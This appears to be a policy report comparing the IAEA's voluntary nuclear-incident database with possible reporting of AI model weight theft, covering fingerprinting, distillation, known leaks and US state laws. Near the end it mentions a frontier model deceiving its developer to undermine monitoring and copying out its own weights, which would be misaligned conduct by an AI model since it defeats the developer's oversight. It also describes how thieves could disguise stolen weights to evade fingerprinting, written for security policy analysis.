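The IAEA can document that states receive and request the analysis. According to its *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025), in the twelve months to June 2025 the secretariat processed 204 incident forms, issued its quarterly summaries, wrote eight reports for major public events and answered numerous requests for data. A government preparing for a large sports event, for instance, could learn what had gone missing in the region and what kinds of material smugglers had recently tried to sell. But the 2025 report's account of the database gives no example of a host that moved a detector or changed a plan as a result.

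The closest documented link between the database and a practical measure concerns transport. When the IAEA released a publication on the security of material in transport, Heather Looney, who headed its section for the security of materials and facilities, cited the database. She said transport accounted for more than half of all reported thefts, which highlighted the importance of stronger security measures. The agency was thus using the finding to encourage states to follow its guidance, though this does not establish that the finding led the IAEA to write it.

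The agency also runs training on transport security. In the year to June 2025 it held exercises in Tbilisi, Bogotá and Lusaka, a planning workshop in Beijing, and workshops on inspections in Havana and Abidjan. It also finished drafting a technical guide with a group of Ibero-American regulators on transport within their countries. These activities would make sense as a response to the IAEA's own statistics, but the *Nuclear Security Report 2025* lists them separately from the database and does not attribute the training to the database's findings in either place.

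According to the IAEA, new portal monitors led to more reports. The reports may well have persuaded some governments in turn to buy more monitors, but the agency's factsheets and announcements contain no example of this.

The most direct benefit the IAEA claims is that states improve the chances of recovering lost or stolen material by reporting it. Its announcements for 2023, 2024 and 2025 all include this claim, but none describes a source that police found because an official recognised it from another country's report. The claim is reasonable, though a single well-described recovery would support it better than the general statement does.

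Secrecy may partly explain the lack of published examples. A government that changed its transport routes after reading about a theft abroad could not easily announce the new routes or identify the country whose report it had read. The lack of examples is therefore only weak evidence that the database has had no effect. Without such examples, though, outsiders have to judge the database's value largely from the assurances of the IAEA, which has an interest in the programme's success.

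Theft statistics are also not enough to judge whether the guidance and training work. Transport's share of thefts has risen despite them, but nobody knows how many thefts would have happened otherwise. A country could run a better test by comparing thefts per shipment before and after it introduced a new rule, such as a ban on leaving radioactive devices in unattended vehicles. It would need its own records because the published totals do not break incidents down by country.

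In October 2024, 99 participants from 76 IAEA member states and six international organisations attended a meeting of the database's points of contact in Vienna, which normally takes place every three years. They suggested meeting more often, reviewing some of the ways states report, and holding more training, including online training.

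## Why do states report voluntarily, and how much goes unreported?

Most participating states report nothing in a given year. According to the IAEA, 31 of the 145 reported at least one incident in 2023, 32 did in 2024, and 34 did in 2025.

| Year | States that reported | Incidents they reported | Incidents per reporting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 36 | 189 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 31 | 168 | 5.4 |
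| 2024 | 32 | 147 | 4.6 |
| 2025 | 34 | 236 | 6.9 |

The 2019 figures come from Power Technology's *IAEA reports 189 nuclear and radioactive material incidents in 2019*. In 2018, 49 states reported. Membership has grown from just over 120 in 2013, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Global Incidents and Trafficking Database*. Somalia and Togo were the latest to join, in 2023. The yearly totals do not show whether the same thirty or so countries report every time.

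Any state, whether or not it belongs to the IAEA, can join by writing to the agency's Division of Nuclear Security and naming a point of contact. Participating states get access to other states' reports, which is a good reason to join. But the IAEA's guidelines don't require them to file any reports themselves, so access is only a weak reason to report.

### What silence can mean

A state that reports nothing for a year may have had no incidents. A small country with a few radioactive sources in its hospitals can easily go several years without losing one. But a state's authorities may also have missed an incident, or known about it and not reported it.

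A state with weak regulation can easily miss an incident. Pack and Lee (2015) pointed out in *CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* that a country that has never had its radioactive material under control cannot tell when some of it goes missing. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies found significant evidence of illegal uranium mining and shipment in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but no report of a specific incident credible enough to enter in its own database.

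Information about an incident can also fail to reach a state's point of contact. Police, for example, may tell only the courts about a case under investigation. The IAEA's guidelines therefore advise points of contact to include the police in their national networks. They also suggest keeping a national register of incidents, including those awaiting clearance and not yet reported to the IAEA.

Governments also differ on which events to report. *Nuclear Trafficking Issues in the Black Sea Region* (Zaitseva and Steinhäusler, 2014) reports that customs officers in two southern regions of Russia detected 7,311 attempts to move radioactive goods across the border in 2010. The authorities classed only 17 of these as administrative or criminal offences. Most of the rest involved naturally radioactive materials and scrap metal. A government could count a handful of incidents or several thousand,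 depending on its criteria, while the ITDB receives reports of about 180 a year worldwide.

### Reasons to report and reasons to hold back

The best reason for a state to report missing material is that someone abroad may find it. This matters most when the material may have crossed a border, because the state's police cannot search abroad. Once the material has been recovered, the state gains much less from reporting the incident.

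Reporting to the database can also help a government follow IAEA guidance, which recommends that states tell others about any loss of control that could affect them. Points of contact can also work out together how material found in one country left another, and whether it left legally.

Some points of contact found it a burden to report minor incidents one by one, so at their request the IAEA created a shorter form that covers a whole quarter. States may use it only for Group III incidents that involve contaminated material or sources weaker than 100 megabecquerels (100 million radioactive decays per second). Any theft, and any incident with nuclear material, still needs a full report.

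States hold back partly for political reasons. Pack and Lee suggested that some governments avoid reporting openly because the public understands the health effects of radiation poorly, and headlines about a lost source cause alarm out of proportion to the danger. A confidential database removes most of that risk. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies noted that some states supply data to the ITDB only on the understanding that it will stay confidential. But some governments may find it more awkward to disclose incidents to the other participants than to the public.

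Other obstacles are administrative. Classification rules may limit what a point of contact can send, and a prosecution can delay the release of key facts, including exactly what the material was. When several agencies hold relevant information, the point of contact has to agree with each on what to share, so one reluctant agency can hold up the report. The database's terms of reference encourage states to send information within 24 hours if possible, but the IAEA acknowledges that they rarely do.

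A government probably has least to gain from reporting when another country has already seized material stolen from one of its plants. That material no longer has to be found, and a report would amount to admitting that the government's security had failed.

### How reporting habits change the totals

According to Nuclear Engineering International, incidents reported to the ITDB rose steadily from 1993 to 2007, with a notable increase in the last two years because one state had changed its reporting practice. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler, citing an earlier IAEA factsheet, place the peak in 2006 and add that the state returned to its old practice in 2007. Anyone who saw only the graph might mistake this change in one state's reporting for a worldwide rise in lost and stolen material.

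Late reports have a similar effect. According to the IAEA, they explain the 61 per cent rise from 147 incidents in 2024 to 236 in 2025. Each yearly figure is the number of incidents states reported that year, whenever they took place, so a gauge lost in 2012 but reported in 2025 would count towards 2025. The cumulative totals confirm this, rising by exactly 147 and then 236, from 4,243 at the end of 2023 to 4,390 a year later and 4,626 at the end of 2025.

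The database stores the date of each incident and the date it was reported. Participating states can search by either, so they can check whether more material really went missing in 2025. Outsiders cannot check this because the IAEA's public announcements do not break down the 236 incidents by year of occurrence.

The pandemic offers another test, because CNS was also counting incidents from public sources. The IAEA's count fell from 189 in 2019 to 111 in 2020, and was 120 in 2021. CNS found 167, 183 and 169 incidents in the same years. Meyer's *Overview of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database* notes a dip in the United States, Canada and France in the spring of 2020, followed by a return to normal. The longer decline in the ITDB may therefore reflect officials working from home more than better care of radioactive sources. However, most of CNS's incidents come from a few countries,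 so it could have missed a real decline elsewhere.

Police methods affect the figures too. In *Nuclear Trafficking*, Zaitseva (2010) found that the yearly number of cases in which someone hoped to profit from selling material almost exactly matched the number uncovered by police or intelligence agencies. Germany stopped using undercover buyers after the Munich plutonium affair of 1994, and Zaitseva and Steinhäusler link this decision to a fall of about half in recorded incidents worldwide in 1996 and 1997. There may have been just as many sellers as before, but fewer undercover police to detect them.

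### Comparison with public sources

Two groups of researchers have built databases that do not depend on what governments choose to tell the IAEA. Lyudmila Zaitseva and Friedrich Steinhäusler founded the older one at Stanford University in 1999, and it moved to the University of Salzburg in 2004. It combines cases that states have confirmed to the IAEA with cases from the press and other open sources. CNS began its database in 2013, searching regulators' publications and news reports in 11 to 14 languages, and stopped updating it in February 2023.

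| | ITDB | Stanford–Salzburg | CNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Governments' reports and confirmations | ITDB cases plus open sources | Regulators' publications and news reports |
| Incidents from | 1993 | 1991 | 2013 |
| Who can use it | Participants, within limits | Anyone with the owners' permission | Anyone |
| Incidents | 2,331 (to end of 2012) | Over 3,000 (by April 2014) | 1,558 (to end of 2021) |

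The secretariat also monitors the news, but it counts an incident only if the state concerned reports or confirms it. For 1993 to 1999, the Salzburg researchers had 300 cases that states had not confirmed, enough to almost double the official number. The gap later narrowed. Their list was about 1.6 times as long as the ITDB in 2010 and about 1.3 times as long by 2014, although the periods do not match exactly.

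Not every additional case is real. Lawlor (2011) describes the Salzburg entries as incidents that independent experts have investigated and verified, but Zaitseva says some are unconfirmed. Of the 50 cases on the list that involved HEU or weapons-usable plutonium, she considered only 26 credible. The 300 additional cases from the 1990s are therefore better read as an upper limit on the number of real incidents the researchers had found than as a count of incidents that governments concealed.

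CNS's yearly totals used to be close to the IAEA's, and in 2019 CNS found only 22 fewer incidents. But each database must have contained many incidents that the other lacked. According to Meyer, Lengacher and Oh's *2019 Archive of The CNS Global Incidents and Trafficking Database*, six countries accounted for 83 per cent of CNS's incidents that year, while the ITDB's came from 36 countries.

For 2020 and 2021 together, CNS found 352 incidents and the IAEA recorded 231. In 2021, CNS counted 150 incidents in the United States alone, more than the 120 that the IAEA recorded worldwide. At least 30 American incidents were therefore missing from that year's ITDB total, and probably many more, since other countries reported too. Perhaps American officials consider many of them too trivial for the ITDB, or report them late. Embarrassment is an unlikely reason, because information about these incidents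 was already public.

Russia is harder to assess because it does not routinely publish incidents. Meyer found documents in which the Russian public health agency counted 209 events involving loss of control over radiation sources in 2018 and 192 in 2019. CNS, relying on the media, had found only 50 Russian incidents from 2013 to 2021. The agency's count is broader, since it includes, for example, travellers who set off radiation alarms at the border.

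Even so, 192 is more than the 189 incidents that 36 countries together reported to the ITDB in 2019. If Russia was one of the 36, it reported at most 154, because the other 35 each reported at least one. The remaining events may all have been too minor for the ITDB, but checking this requires access to both sets of records.

### Uranium and plutonium from Russia

Cases involving HEU or plutonium are few enough for researchers to check one by one. In 2004 Zaitseva and Steinhausler listed 25 highly credible cases. States had confirmed 17 of them to the IAEA. Officials had publicly confirmed the other eight, but their governments had not reported them to the database, and the researchers did not know why. Slow paperwork, disagreement between agencies or reluctance to invite questions from the IAEA would explain this better than fear of publicity, since the cases were already public.

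Their 2014 paper counts 19 credible cases of unauthorised possession, involving almost 20 kilograms of material. According to the paper, Russia had not confirmed four of them to the ITDB:

| Date | Place | HEU | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | Podolsk | 1.5 kg | 90% |
| July 1993 | Andreeva Guba | 1.8 kg | 36% |
| November 1993 | Polyarny | 4.5 kg | 20% |
| 2000 | Elektrostal | 3.7 kg | 21% |

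These four cases account for 11.5 kilograms, or 59 per cent of the total weight. The Podolsk seizure happened before 1993, when the ITDB's statistics begin, but the share is still about 55 per cent without it. A database can therefore miss most of the material even if it contains most of the known cases.

The IAEA dates the last seizure of kilograms of weapons-usable material to 1994, which is reassuring, but the Elektrostal case would move that date to 2000. The researchers also list a seizure of 1.7 kilograms in Moscow in June 1995, which they mark as confirmed to the IAEA. That seizure also conflicts with the agency's date, and the reason is unclear.

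Other countries have seized smaller amounts. Zaitseva wrote in 2010 that investigators had traced all the HEU and plutonium seized in Germany, the Czech Republic, Bulgaria, France and Georgia to Russia, but that the Russian authorities had never confirmed its origin or named the plants it came from. In October 2009 a load of stainless steel from St Petersburg set off a radiation alarm at a Dutch scrap dealer's gate because it contained a piece of metal contaminated with HEU. The Dutch authorities reported the find to the IAEA. Other states could therefore learn where the metal had turned up, but preventing another such case would require finding out which plant it came from.

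Some thefts go unreported because the government does not know about them. In the Podolsk case, an engineer at the Luch plant stole a few grams of HEU almost every day for four months, too little at a time for the plant's accounting to detect. The police caught him by chance at a railway station. In this and several other cases, the plant's managers learned of the theft only after the police had recovered the material.

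The Russian authorities knew about many other cases. In 1999 Victor Yerastov, head of nuclear accounting at the atomic energy ministry, said that its facilities had recorded 52 diversions of nuclear material from 1992 to 1995. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler found only 21 thefts in Russia in those years, using both the IAEA's confirmed cases and open sources. Unless the ministry used a much broader definition, most of the 52 had reached neither the ITDB nor the press.

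In the mid-1990s, Russia's Federal Security Service estimated that officials were intercepting 30 to 40 per cent of diverted nuclear material. Zaitseva inferred that thieves may have taken more weapons-usable material than anyone has recovered. States cannot report thefts that nobody has noticed, so the database would miss these cases even if every state reported everything it knew.

### Estimating what both lists miss

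Researchers can compare two separate lists of incidents to estimate how many are missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many marked ones are in a second catch.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that governments have reported 200 incidents and researchers have found 150 in the press, and that 60 incidents are on both lists. The researchers have found 60 of the governments' 200 incidents, or 30 per cent. If they are equally good at finding all other incidents, their 150 are also 30 per cent of the true total, which must then be 500:

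200 × 150 / 60 = 500

The two lists together contain 290 different incidents (200 + 150 − 60), so about 210 are on neither.

The calculation works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. Suppose the researchers copy 50 incidents they had missed from the governments' list. They now have 200 incidents, and 110 are on both lists. The estimate falls to 200 × 200 / 110, or about 364, although the actual number of incidents hasn't changed. If they copy the entire government list, they have 290 incidents, 200 of them shared, and the formula gives 200 × 290 / 200 = 290, which leaves out all 210 incidents missing from both lists.

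The Stanford–Salzburg database has this problem because it includes the cases states have confirmed to the IAEA. Comparing it with the ITDB in this way would suggest that the researchers had missed nothing, which is hard to believe given Yerastov's figure.

The CNS database is a better second list because its staff worked from regulators' publications and the press, but it would still not be fully independent of the ITDB. A spectacular theft is likely to get into both the newspapers and the ITDB, while a gauge that quietly disappears may get into neither, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate will be too high if some governments report only to the IAEA and others mainly to their own public, because few incidents will then be on both lists. It will also be too high if the two lists describe the same incident so differently that nobody recognises the match.

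Separate estimates for each country and type of material would reduce these errors. Participating states could try this for 2013 to 2021 by comparing their ITDB records with CNS's public file, but outsiders cannot because they see only the ITDB's totals.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

Critics of voluntary reporting often object that governments can leave out whatever they like. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies raised this concern about the ITDB in 2013 and added that participants may apply different criteria. A binding rule could set a common threshold and a deadline, and it would give a government's point of contact a stronger argument when another agency refuses to release information.

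Experience within countries offers some support. According to Meyer and colleagues, the six countries that supply most of CNS's incidents are the only ones that mandate public reporting. They argue that the high numbers reflect a commitment to reducing incidents, and that routine reports, which often describe what the owner has since changed, can strengthen security culture. This evidence is limited because CNS relies heavily on official publications, so countries that publish were bound to dominate its list. A national regulator can also inspect a company and withdraw its licence, whereas the ITDB secretariat has no such power over a government.

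A mandate also doesn't guarantee steady reporting. South Korea is one of the six, but CNS found only one qualifying incident there from 2014 to 2021. Belgium had one to three incidents a year before dropping to none in 2020 and 2021, and its regulator did not answer CNS's inquiry about the drop.

The main argument against mandatory reporting is that it could make governments less candid or lead them to leave the programme. Some already insist on confidentiality as a condition of supplying data. If a report became evidence that a state had met or broken a legal duty, its lawyers would probably want to approve every sentence, and the narrative would be the first part to lose detail. A state that disliked the rule could leave, and the others would lose whatever it now reports. But this is a prediction, since the ITDB has never required states to report. As a voluntary programme it has attracted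 more and more members, but fewer than a quarter of them now report in a typical year. If a state that never reports left, the others would lose little information.

Requiring states to report would also not help countries that cannot detect their own losses. Pack and Lee thought the most promising way to improve reporting there was to help these countries build up their regulation. They pointed to the IAEA's advisory services and to assistance under United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to maintain controls against trafficking in weapons materials. They expected much less progress with governments that know about incidents and prefer not to disclose them.

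A limited duty might avoid some of these difficulties. For example, participants could agree to send a short statement each year if they know of no incidents. That would distinguish a government that has checked and found nothing from one that has not replied, without requiring anyone to describe a theft. A government could still hide an incident, but it would have to lie to the other participants, whereas today it can send nothing.

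## What would count as theft or leakage of AI model weights?

Unlike the owner of a missing radioactive source, a developer whose AI model weights have been copied still has the original and continues to serve customers with the model as before.

Weights attract thieves because they hold the result of expensive training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs, but needs enough computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) to run it. The weights themselves may reveal the architecture. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that the incentive to steal grows as models become more powerful and more costly to develop.

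### Missing material and copied files

| | Nuclear and other radioactive material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| After a theft | The owner has lost the item | The owner still has the original |
| How the owner may notice | A stock check, an empty store | Access logs, unusual network traffic, a copy that turns up elsewhere |
| Size of the loss | Mass and radioactivity | The files that somebody copied, if the logs record them |
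| Detection on the way | Radiation monitors at borders and scrapyards | Nothing comparable once the files have left the developer's network |
| Number of holders | One at a time, unless somebody divides the material | Any number |
| Recovery | Police can return the item | Police can seize a copy but cannot prove it was the only one |
| Change over time | Decays at a known rate | Does not decay, though newer models may make it less valuable |

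Probably the most important difference is that recovering stolen weights may not end the danger, whereas returning a stolen gauge to its owner does. Police who seize a drive containing the weights have only one copy, and at best they might find a record suggesting that nobody made another. The chance of recovery, which is the main reason to report a loss to the ITDB, is therefore a much weaker reason to report stolen weights. A quick report could still help if it reached a file-sharing site before many people had downloaded the files.

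The largest models already took up terabytes in 2024, and RAND expected their size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. But a terabyte fits on a portable drive, and border guards have no instrument that can tell stolen weights from other files.

Many developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and RAND saw no value in securing individual copies once weights are public. If a company trains a public model further on its own data, only the modified version is secret. The IAEA ranks sealed sources by the harm they could do. A similar scale for weights would have to rank models by what a thief could do with them, but in 2024 RAND called assessing large-scale risks from models a "nascent field".

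### Translating the incident types

The ITDB sorts incidents into 14 types. Seven situations that it covers have a recognisable counterpart for weights:

| Incident with material | Incident with weights | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Somebody copies secret weights without permission, or steals a device containing them | Well, except that the original usually stays in place |
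| Attempted theft | Somebody tries to copy weights and fails | Only if reliable logs show that nothing left |
| Missing item | A developer cannot find a drive that contains weights | Well, though a thief cannot use encrypted files without the key |
| Unauthorised possession | A person or company holds or runs weights without permission | Well, but the holder may not know where they came from |
| Discovery of uncontrolled material | A copy appears on a public website | Partly, because removing it does not remove the copies people have already made |
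| Misdirected delivery | A developer sends weights to the wrong customer, or gives the wrong people access | Partly, because the recipient can delete the files but cannot prove it kept no copy |
| Scam | A seller offers weights that he does not have, or a free model under a false name | Very well |

Contaminated scrap has no real equivalent for model weights, which do not get into other products by accident the way a radioactive source can get into steel when it is melted down with scrap. The nearest case would be a company that unknowingly builds a product on a stolen model because somebody had uploaded it under another name.

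A reporting system for weights would also need to cover exposure as an incident type, which matters much less for physical material. If a hospital leaves a storeroom unlocked for a week and finds every radioactive source still inside, it has had a security lapse but lost nothing. If a developer leaves weights on an open server for a week, any number of people may have copied them, and the files will look the same afterwards. Only the access records can show whether anyone copied the weights, and those records may be missing or incomplete.

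A database limited to confirmed thefts would leave out most cases in which model weights were exposed to outsiders. It would also make developers that keep poor records look more secure than they are, because they could truthfully say they had no evidence of copying. The ITDB has a similar weakness with contaminated goods, because countries without radiation detectors don't find any. A database for model weights could record separately whether outsiders could reach the weights, whether they did, and whether they copied them.

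Intent is often as hard to establish for copied or missing weights as for a gauge stolen from a van. An employee who copies weights to a personal drive shortly before leaving may plan to sell them or may want to finish work at home. Someone who steals a drive from an office may have wanted only the hardware, not the weights on it. Investigators might eventually resolve these cases by finding the person, but that is unlikely with an anonymous upload and impossible when weights were left exposed with no record of who accessed them. A category like the ITDB's Group II, for incidents of undetermined intent, would probably fill up quickly.

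Scams may be common too, because a swindler can easily rename a free model and offer it as stolen weights, whereas fake plutonium needs at least a convincing container. A careful buyer could compare the model's answers with those of the real one. The developer could check more reliably by asking for a small part of the file and comparing it with the original.

### Tracing a copy to its developer

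If police find weights on a seized server, the simplest way to check whether they match a developer's is to compare hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from files. Identical files have the same hash, so the developer can supply the code without handing over the weights. However, changing even one number in the file produces a different hash, and a thief may well have trained the model further or compressed it.

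A fingerprint is a feature that remains recognisable after such changes. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with different weights even if their designs are identical. A developer can therefore line up its own weights with the suspect model's and calculate how similar they are. One common measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for identical lists of numbers and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

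Further training lowers the score gradually. As a simplified example, suppose the thief's changes are unrelated to the original weights and their overall size is a fraction r of the size of the original. The similarity is then

1 / √(1 + r²)

The score is 0.995 when the changes are one tenth the size of the original, and still 0.71 when they are as large as the original. Two unrelated lists of a billion random numbers would typically score about 0.00003. Unrelated models can score higher than that because real weights are not purely random, but a lightly modified copy should still be easy to distinguish from them.

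A thief who tries to disguise a stolen model is harder to detect than one who merely adapts it. The thief can rearrange the numbers inside the model in ways that don't affect its answers, so comparing weights one by one fails and investigators need measures that ignore the arrangement. A thief could also train a new model on the stolen model's answers, and the new weights need not resemble the original ones at all. Fingerprinting is therefore better at confirming a match than at ruling one out.

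A suspect company often lets outsiders query its model but not examine the weights. The developer that suspects theft can then check the answers for responses distinctive to its own model, including ones it deliberately trained in. But a model trained on another model's answers may produce some of the same responses without anyone having stolen the weights. Similar answers are a reason to investigate, but they are weaker evidence of theft than matching weights.

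A fingerprint shared by every copy identifies the model but not the person who leaked it. To trace the leak, the developer would have to put a different mark in the copy it gives to each customer or hosting company, and record who received which copy. It would also have to cooperate after the theft. If it did not want to admit the theft, it could decline to say whether a copy was its own, much as the Russian authorities never confirmed the origin of highly enriched uranium seized abroad.

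### Distillation, stolen access and stolen designs

Distillation means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute in Washington, describes a weaker "student" model learning from a stronger "teacher". The student's developer saves much of the cost of training and may not need to hack anything, since it can question the teacher through ordinary customer accounts.

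American developers have made several such accusations. FDD recounts that OpenAI and Microsoft accused the Chinese company DeepSeek shortly after it released its R1 model in January 2025, and that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026. By September, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA were accusing six China-based companies of large-scale campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

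Whether distillation belongs in the same database as weight theft depends on what the database is for. RAND included it in its study, which covered "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights. Including it makes sense if the aim is to know who has acquired a dangerous capability, because a good enough distilled model could be as dangerous as a stolen copy. It makes less sense if the aim is to find weaknesses in how developers store their weights. A distillation campaign leaves evidence in customer accounts, which the developer can close. Someone who has copied the weights can run the model on other machines, where the developer cannot monitor or restrict it.

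Weight theft and distillation are also hard to count together. A theft usually happens at a particular time and place, but a distillation campaign may run for months through many accounts, so a developer could report it as one incident or as thousands. Minor cases made trafficking harder to pick out in the ITDB, and a weight database that included distillation would probably have the same problem. Separate categories would keep both kinds of information usable.

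Criminals can also steal access to a model without copying its weights. They use a victim's credentials to run large language models and resell the service, which security companies call LLMjacking. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites incidents in which the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day. The victim can end this by cancelling the credentials, but has no similar way to stop someone from using copied weights.

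Stolen weights are useful much sooner than stolen code or designs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models. A stolen technique could therefore save a rival developer a great deal of money, but it is of little use to someone without the data and computers to train a model.

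Techniques are also harder to track. They exist in documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can give one away in conversation. Few such leaks would make a clear incident report. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, so a thief who copies weights may obtain both.

News reports often call all of these events breaches. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* covers two cases that would not count as weight theft. Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours. Some users of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, briefly saw unreleased models in a menu and tried them, but they did not obtain the weights.

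### Known leaks

In 2024, RAND knew of one clear case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

Meta offered LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and by early March somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a Mistral model also appeared online. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer, and said the copy carried a watermark.

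Neither leak seems to have required a break-in at the developer, because both companies had already given the weights to outsiders. Most reported thefts of radioactive material also happen away from the owner's storage site. Under the table's categories, both cases are discoveries of a copy online after an unauthorised release. The motive was probably not profit, since whoever posted the files gave them away.

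No leading developer has publicly confirmed a theft of its model weights in 2025 or 2026. The closest case is Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that intruders were using its internal credentials. It said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*), but on 9 November it announced that the intruders had reached passwords, keys, datasets and "incomplete model weights" in a limited set of accounts.

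*Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the phrase "incomplete models", which could mean that the intruders reached only parts of the files or that the models were still in training. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) translates "incomplete" into Chinese as "unfinished". A model saved partway through training may work reasonably well, but a file with large parts missing may not run at all. It is also unclear whether the intruders copied the weights or only had access to them.

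Fireworks linked the intrusion to a group that sells stolen access to language models. The weights may have been incidental, like a radioactive gauge that happens to be inside a stolen van. The intrusion was plainly criminal, but whether the intruders wanted the weights is undetermined.

The classification would also have depended on when the incident was reported. A report in the first week would have said that no weights were involved, and Fireworks took about a month to correct that. Any database of such incidents would have to let companies revise their first reports, as the ITDB does.

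The reporting channel would also have to avoid counting one intrusion several times. Uber, Cursor and Notion each published a notice about its own incident and traced it to Fireworks, although, as David points out, nobody has publicly confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three. If weights belonging to several customers leak from one host, the host and every customer could each file a report.

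### Would a developer notice?

RAND's 2024 study shows why the short list of public cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts and published sources, it identified 38 ways in which an attacker might obtain weights, in nine categories that included physical access, suppliers and bribery as well as hacking. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them in the real world, though mostly against other targets. The study then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should probably stop:

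| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making completely untargeted attempts |
| 2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations |

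Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still use these five levels for weights and have added five more for techniques and know-how. A company can choose a different level for each, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques.

The levels also affect what a company could report, because a company at a low level could honestly report no incidents for years while somebody was copying its weights. At level 1 it keeps a basic record of who had access. At level 2 it logs all sensitive interactions with the weights and monitors copies across its network, but RAND did not design this level to stop insiders. Level 3 adds automatic detection of unusual activity and restricts authorised users to software that makes copying harder. At level 4 the hardware also protects the logs from intruders who might alter them to hide a theft.

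Thefts by the most capable attackers are the least likely to be counted. According to RAND, most advanced intruders, including state agencies, remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public. Some governments may therefore know about thefts of weights that the developers have not noticed.

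A theft in 2026 might not become known until 2029. By then, the developer may have deleted the logs that could have shown which model the intruders copied. Like the ITDB, a record of weight thefts would need to store the date of the incident separately from the date of the report.

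## What reporting of weight theft exists today?

Three US states require frontier developers to report serious incidents, but in all three a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to injury or death. The European Union's rules are broader, and six large companies share information about threats under a voluntary agreement. None of these arrangements works like the ITDB, in which every participating government can read the others' reports.

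### Three state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, as The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance* reported.

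The laws cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also share a definition of a "critical safety incident". It appears in the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Any of the following qualifies:

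- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorised alteration or exfiltration, if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- deception by a frontier model to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

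Exfiltration means copying the weights out of the developer's systems. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident only counts if the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

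| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
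| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public-records law | Exempt from the public-records law | Exempt from the public-records law |
| First yearly summary | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### A theft with no known victim

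If a developer discovered in June 2027 that somebody had copied its best model's weights in March, and it knew of nobody who had been harmed, none of the three states would require a report.

If the thief used the copy in 2028 to help poison someone, the theft would become reportable only once the developer learned of the poisoning and connected it to the stolen copy. That might never happen, because the developer cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's machines. Even if it did, the report would come too late to protect the victim.

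The rest of the definition would rarely cover weight theft. The catastrophic-risk clause concerns what a frontier model does, so it excludes ordinary theft by a person. It might cover an AI agent that stole weights without human oversight if the loss exceeded $1 billion. The laws count intangible property, but a developer that still has the original weights would have to show what it had lost, and New York excludes any fall in the value of a company's shares. If a model deceived its developer and copied out its own weights, the deception clause might apply even without an injury.

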